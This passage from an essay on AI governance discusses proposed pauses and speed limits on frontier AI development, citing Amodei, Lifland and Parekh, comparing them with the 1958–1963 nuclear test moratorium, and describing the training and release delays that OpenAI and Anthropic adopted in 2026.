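| Speed limit | The company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | The company may not train or deploy models past certain levels of ability unless safety and security have kept up |

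Amodei repeats that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero", but he thinks the right choices could make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The speed limit ends on a set date, so companies could meet its end condition, though an agency could extend the wait. Whether the wait is long enough depends on what people use it for. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case would have needed about 13 working days if they had worked full-time. That fits easily into 60 days, but not quite into the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, which contains only 10 working days.

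Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time such rules would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The gains are modest partly because companies could keep using their previous models for research while they waited.

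The fifth principle is closer to a measured level of risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises it as blocking models that lack "matching gains in safety and security". There is no common scale for comparing gains in ability with gains in safety, so somebody would have to judge whether they match. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable when governments block particular models, but still prefers that to leaving the decision to companies. To slow the whole field, his group favours capping the computing power used for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power far more easily than risk, but a cap would restrict both safe and dangerous research.

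Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

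This gives the first pause an end condition that depends on another country's choice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar in November 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. A pause of this kind can end without making anything safer, but each side knows what would end it and can tell when that has happened, provided cheating is as easy to detect as a large nuclear explosion.

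### The companies' own stops

Companies that reject a general moratorium have paused parts of their own work. OpenAI did so twice in the summer of 2026. Its partial pause over Astra's hacking ability lasted less than four weeks and ended with a release, once the company had judged its own safeguards good enough. Its halt on certain large training runs was fixed at two weeks.

Anthropic's stops were still in force in early December. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. According to Parekh, pretraining was due to start in November but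 will now start in January at the earliest. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the software that detects misuse improves.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during it, though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, since a delay may use up much of a company's lead and still give the rest of the world almost no extra time. What Anthropic does with the six weeks may matter more than the delay itself, if the next model really is harder to steal and better aligned.

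These end conditions are easy to meet partly because the company that sets them also decides when it has met them. For example, Parekh's summary gives no measure of how much the misuse software has to improve. The embedded evaluators who have begun working at Anthropic could check whether a condition has been met, and this would be easier if the company stated in advance what result would let it resume.
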